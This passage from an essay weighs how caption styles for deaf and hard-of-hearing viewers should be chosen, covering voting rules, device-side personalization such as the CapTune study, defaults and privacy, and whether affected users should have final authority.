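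A minimum threshold limits how badly any group can fare while still counting everyone else's preferences. It is hard to decide where to set it, since a minimum of 3 would allow style A but a minimum of 5 would rule out both styles. Thresholds are easier to defend for things that nearly everyone needs, such as text that arrives on time and doesn't reverse the speaker's meaning, than for matters of taste.

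Individual choice has the highest average, 5.4, and nobody has to accept a style they like less. It also respects people's right to decide how they watch. One viewer in the survey by May and colleagues demanded that right when captions censored swear words that hearing viewers could hear: "I am not a child. I can decide for myself". But that average holds only if everyone can find the setting, knows which style suits them and spends no effort choosing.

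Deliberation can produce an option that a vote would not have included. One viewer whom May and colleagues interviewed suggested captioning a sound as most people would interpret it, and describing only its acoustic qualities if the meaning was ambiguous. People who want captions to convey mood and people who want facts might both accept that. Gabriel argues that we should look for principles that people with different values can accept as fair. But discussion takes time, and confident speakers can dominate it. A signing participant may also have to follow it through an interpreter, a few seconds behind. If the group still disagrees afterward, it needs one of the other rules.

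### Adapting captions on the viewer's device

Thompson and colleagues suggest a way to let many viewers each choose their own captions. Broadcasters would work towards sending the full verbatim text with detailed information about sounds, and each viewer's device would adapt it. For a scene in a thriller, the broadcaster might send every word, a description of slow violins growing louder, and notes that Anna is whispering and that a door slams off screen. One viewer's device could display "[Tense music]", another's could display "[Slow violins, getting louder]", and a third might show only the caption for the door.

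Ordinary captions come as a single track of timed text, which limits how far a device can adapt them. May and colleagues designed a richer format in 2024, but its current version is for researchers producing consistent test clips. Putting such a format on television would take a major effort to agree on new technical standards. According to Thompson and colleagues, American televisions don't even let viewers move captions freely, and YouTube is one of the few streaming services that do.

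Under the proposal, evaluators could also check the transmitted information for correctness and completeness, and separately judge how well the device turned it into captions for a particular viewer. Thompson and colleagues think a metric such as NER could help with the second task because it allows for editing. If a caption is wrong, separate scores would show whether the broadcaster or the device caused the error.

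CapTune is an early test of this kind of personalization for sound captions. The caption creator gives examples that set the lower and upper limits for detail and expressiveness. The viewer then picks a point on a ten-by-ten grid, and a language model rewrites the captions within those limits. Viewers can also choose whether a caption names the source of a sound, describes its qualities or imitates it, as "swish" imitates a sword.

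Huang and colleagues tried the system with seven caption creators and twelve DHH viewers. All seven creators valued keeping control over the result. Nine viewers felt more engaged with the videos, and eleven were interested in using the system in everyday life. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it consists of participants' comments on clips of two to eight minutes.

The test also showed that choosing settings takes effort. Seven of the twelve viewers found that adjusting them took trial and error, which distracted them from the video, and nine wanted saved profiles. But all twelve wanted different captions for different kinds of video, so a single profile wouldn't be enough. Some wanted the settings to change from scene to scene, with more detail for sounds whose source they couldn't see.

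Letting a model adapt the captions can also mislead viewers. Seven viewers disliked captions that imposed a meaning on a sound, and one asked whether anyone should trust a caption that called a purr "warm". The model also described one dolphin whistle as high-pitched but not others that were the same, so a viewer who can't hear them might conclude that the sound had changed. One Deaf participant wanted a person to check and adjust the model's wording.

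### What personalization cannot settle

A device can't restore information it never receives. If a captioner drops "not" from "The tests were not positive", no setting will bring it back. Settings also can't undo errors added during transmission. When the text arrives late, the device can match it to the picture only by delaying the picture. Rewriting could make an error harder to notice by turning a garbled sentence into a fluent but false one.

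Someone also has to decide what counts as complete sound information. May and colleagues interviewed five professional captioners, one of whom said they had to "beg and plead" for scripts and usually didn't get them. Without a script, a captioner may not know whether a noise matters to the plot. Too much information can also spoil a story, as when a caption labels a waitress "[Sarah]" before anyone says her name and so reveals that she is an important character. A device could hide the name until the right moment only if the captioner had marked when the audience learns it.

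The proposal makes the conflict over the manager's stutter harder to avoid, because the verbatim text contains every repetition. She would have to trust every device that receives it to apply her preference. The sender could attach a request to hide the repetitions, but her colleague might have set his device to show everything, so someone would still have to decide which setting takes priority.

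People who share a screen still need a common caption style. For *Social, Environmental, and Technical*, researchers asked 15 DHH people about captions that appear only on DHH people's own devices, on everyone's devices, or on one large screen. Private captions let each reader choose a style, but hearing companions can't see them and so can't adjust how they speak. Viewers told May and colleagues that they have little control over anything in cinemas. On a shared screen, the preferences of those who rely most on the text should count most, since a hearing viewer who dislikes the style can still follow the dialogue.

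Many people will never change a setting. *Chapter 2. Captions*, from the American Library Association, points out that viewers may not know that captions are available or how to turn them on. In group viewing, nobody may realise that someone else needs them. The default therefore decides what some people get, as styles A and B can illustrate. Suppose half of the people who would benefit from switching never do:

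| Default | Average rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.1 | 3, for 20% of users |
| B | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 4.95 | 4.5 |

Making B the default lowers the average by only 0.15 points and leaves nobody with a style they rate at 3. A broadcaster can therefore choose a cautious default, as long as viewers who want another style can switch.

Saved settings could also reveal that someone has hearing loss. Teleki and colleagues warn that personalization becomes surveillance when users don't control the model and its data. Storing caption profiles on viewers' devices and letting viewers delete them would reduce that risk.

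### Should affected users have the final say?

Disability activists have long used the slogan "Nothing about us without us". A stronger version of that demand would give affected users final authority over captions and transcripts, not just a say in them.

One argument for giving weight to Deaf and disabled users' preferences is that these users know things others don't. One viewer in the CapTune test didn't know what a whistle sounds like, and understood the caption "[Dolphin whistle]" only when it mentioned a high-pitched squeak. A hearing captioner might have thought the original perfectly clear. Another viewer explained that sound-imitating words may mean little to Deaf people who don't know how sounds are supposed to sound. Teleki and colleagues give a similar example from synthetic speech. A disabled person may want a voice that sounds disabled, which a developer might mistake for a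 defect.

Disability studies takes this argument further. Huang and colleagues describe three models of deafness. In the medical model, hearing loss is a condition that needs treatment. The social model emphasises the barriers that society creates, and the cultural-linguistic model emphasises the languages, experiences and values that deaf people share. A hearing expert can judge how closely captions match the soundtrack if they are only a substitute for hearing. But matching a hearing person's experience may be the wrong goal if deaf people have their own ways of understanding sound. In an online discussion that Huang and colleagues analysed, one person quoted a profoundly deaf acquaintance on the caption "[dramatic music]": "How would I know what dramatic music is, and why would I care?"

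The other main argument for deferring to caption readers is that they bear the consequences of errors. If captions fail during an emergency broadcast, a deaf viewer may miss the warning, while the executive who bought the software has heard it. People who suffer from a bad decision have a strong reason to make a good one. But this argument applies equally to speakers, such as a person whom the software misquotes in a job interview, so it can't give readers authority over everything.

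A common objection is that people may have learned to excuse errors after years of poor service, as some viewers did in the study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues. Familiarity can also shape preferences when nothing is wrong. Many caption users in Britain and the rest of Europe like each speaker's text to have a different colour, but an American viewer found this idea disorientating. Teleki and colleagues report that people who speak through a device can grow attached to a voice that never suited them, and then a better one feels wrong.

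Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have fitted it to limited options. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, warns against using this idea to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. It is fairer to give people better captions for several weeks and then ask again which style they prefer. If they still prefer the old one, outsiders have little reason to overrule them. Researchers have hardly tried this. May and colleagues reviewed 36 papers on sound captions from 2004 to 2024 and found none that followed viewers over time. All the user tests used clips shorter than ten minutes.

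Undetected errors are a more serious objection, because experience alone can't correct them. In the main study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, hearing participants complained about errors in the broadcast captions significantly more than DHH participants did. A deaf panel might therefore approve a service that regularly gets numbers wrong. The panel should keep its authority but get more information. Someone with access to the sound can list the errors, and the panel can decide which ones make the captions unacceptable. The person checking the sound should not also decide how much each error matters, because that would return the judgment to hearing people.

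Other people's interests set a firmer limit on what users' preferences can decide. A captioner interviewed by May and colleagues said it was difficult to identify an unnamed speaker without making assumptions about that person. The label "[Man]" is short and helps the reader, but it may be wrong. A panel of deaf viewers can say that they need a label, but their vote can't determine the speaker's gender. The panel's majority also isn't entitled to choose a text size that members with low vision can't read.

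Affected users therefore have a strong claim to the final say on whether captions work for them, but a weaker claim to decide what the speaker said or how others should see her. In the staff meeting, the deaf colleague should decide whether the captions are good enough to rely on. He also has a strong case for seeing the repetitions during the meeting, because everyone else in the room can hear them. If the company later circulates a transcript, the manager's wishes should count for more, because the transcript will reach people who weren't there and may stay on file for years.
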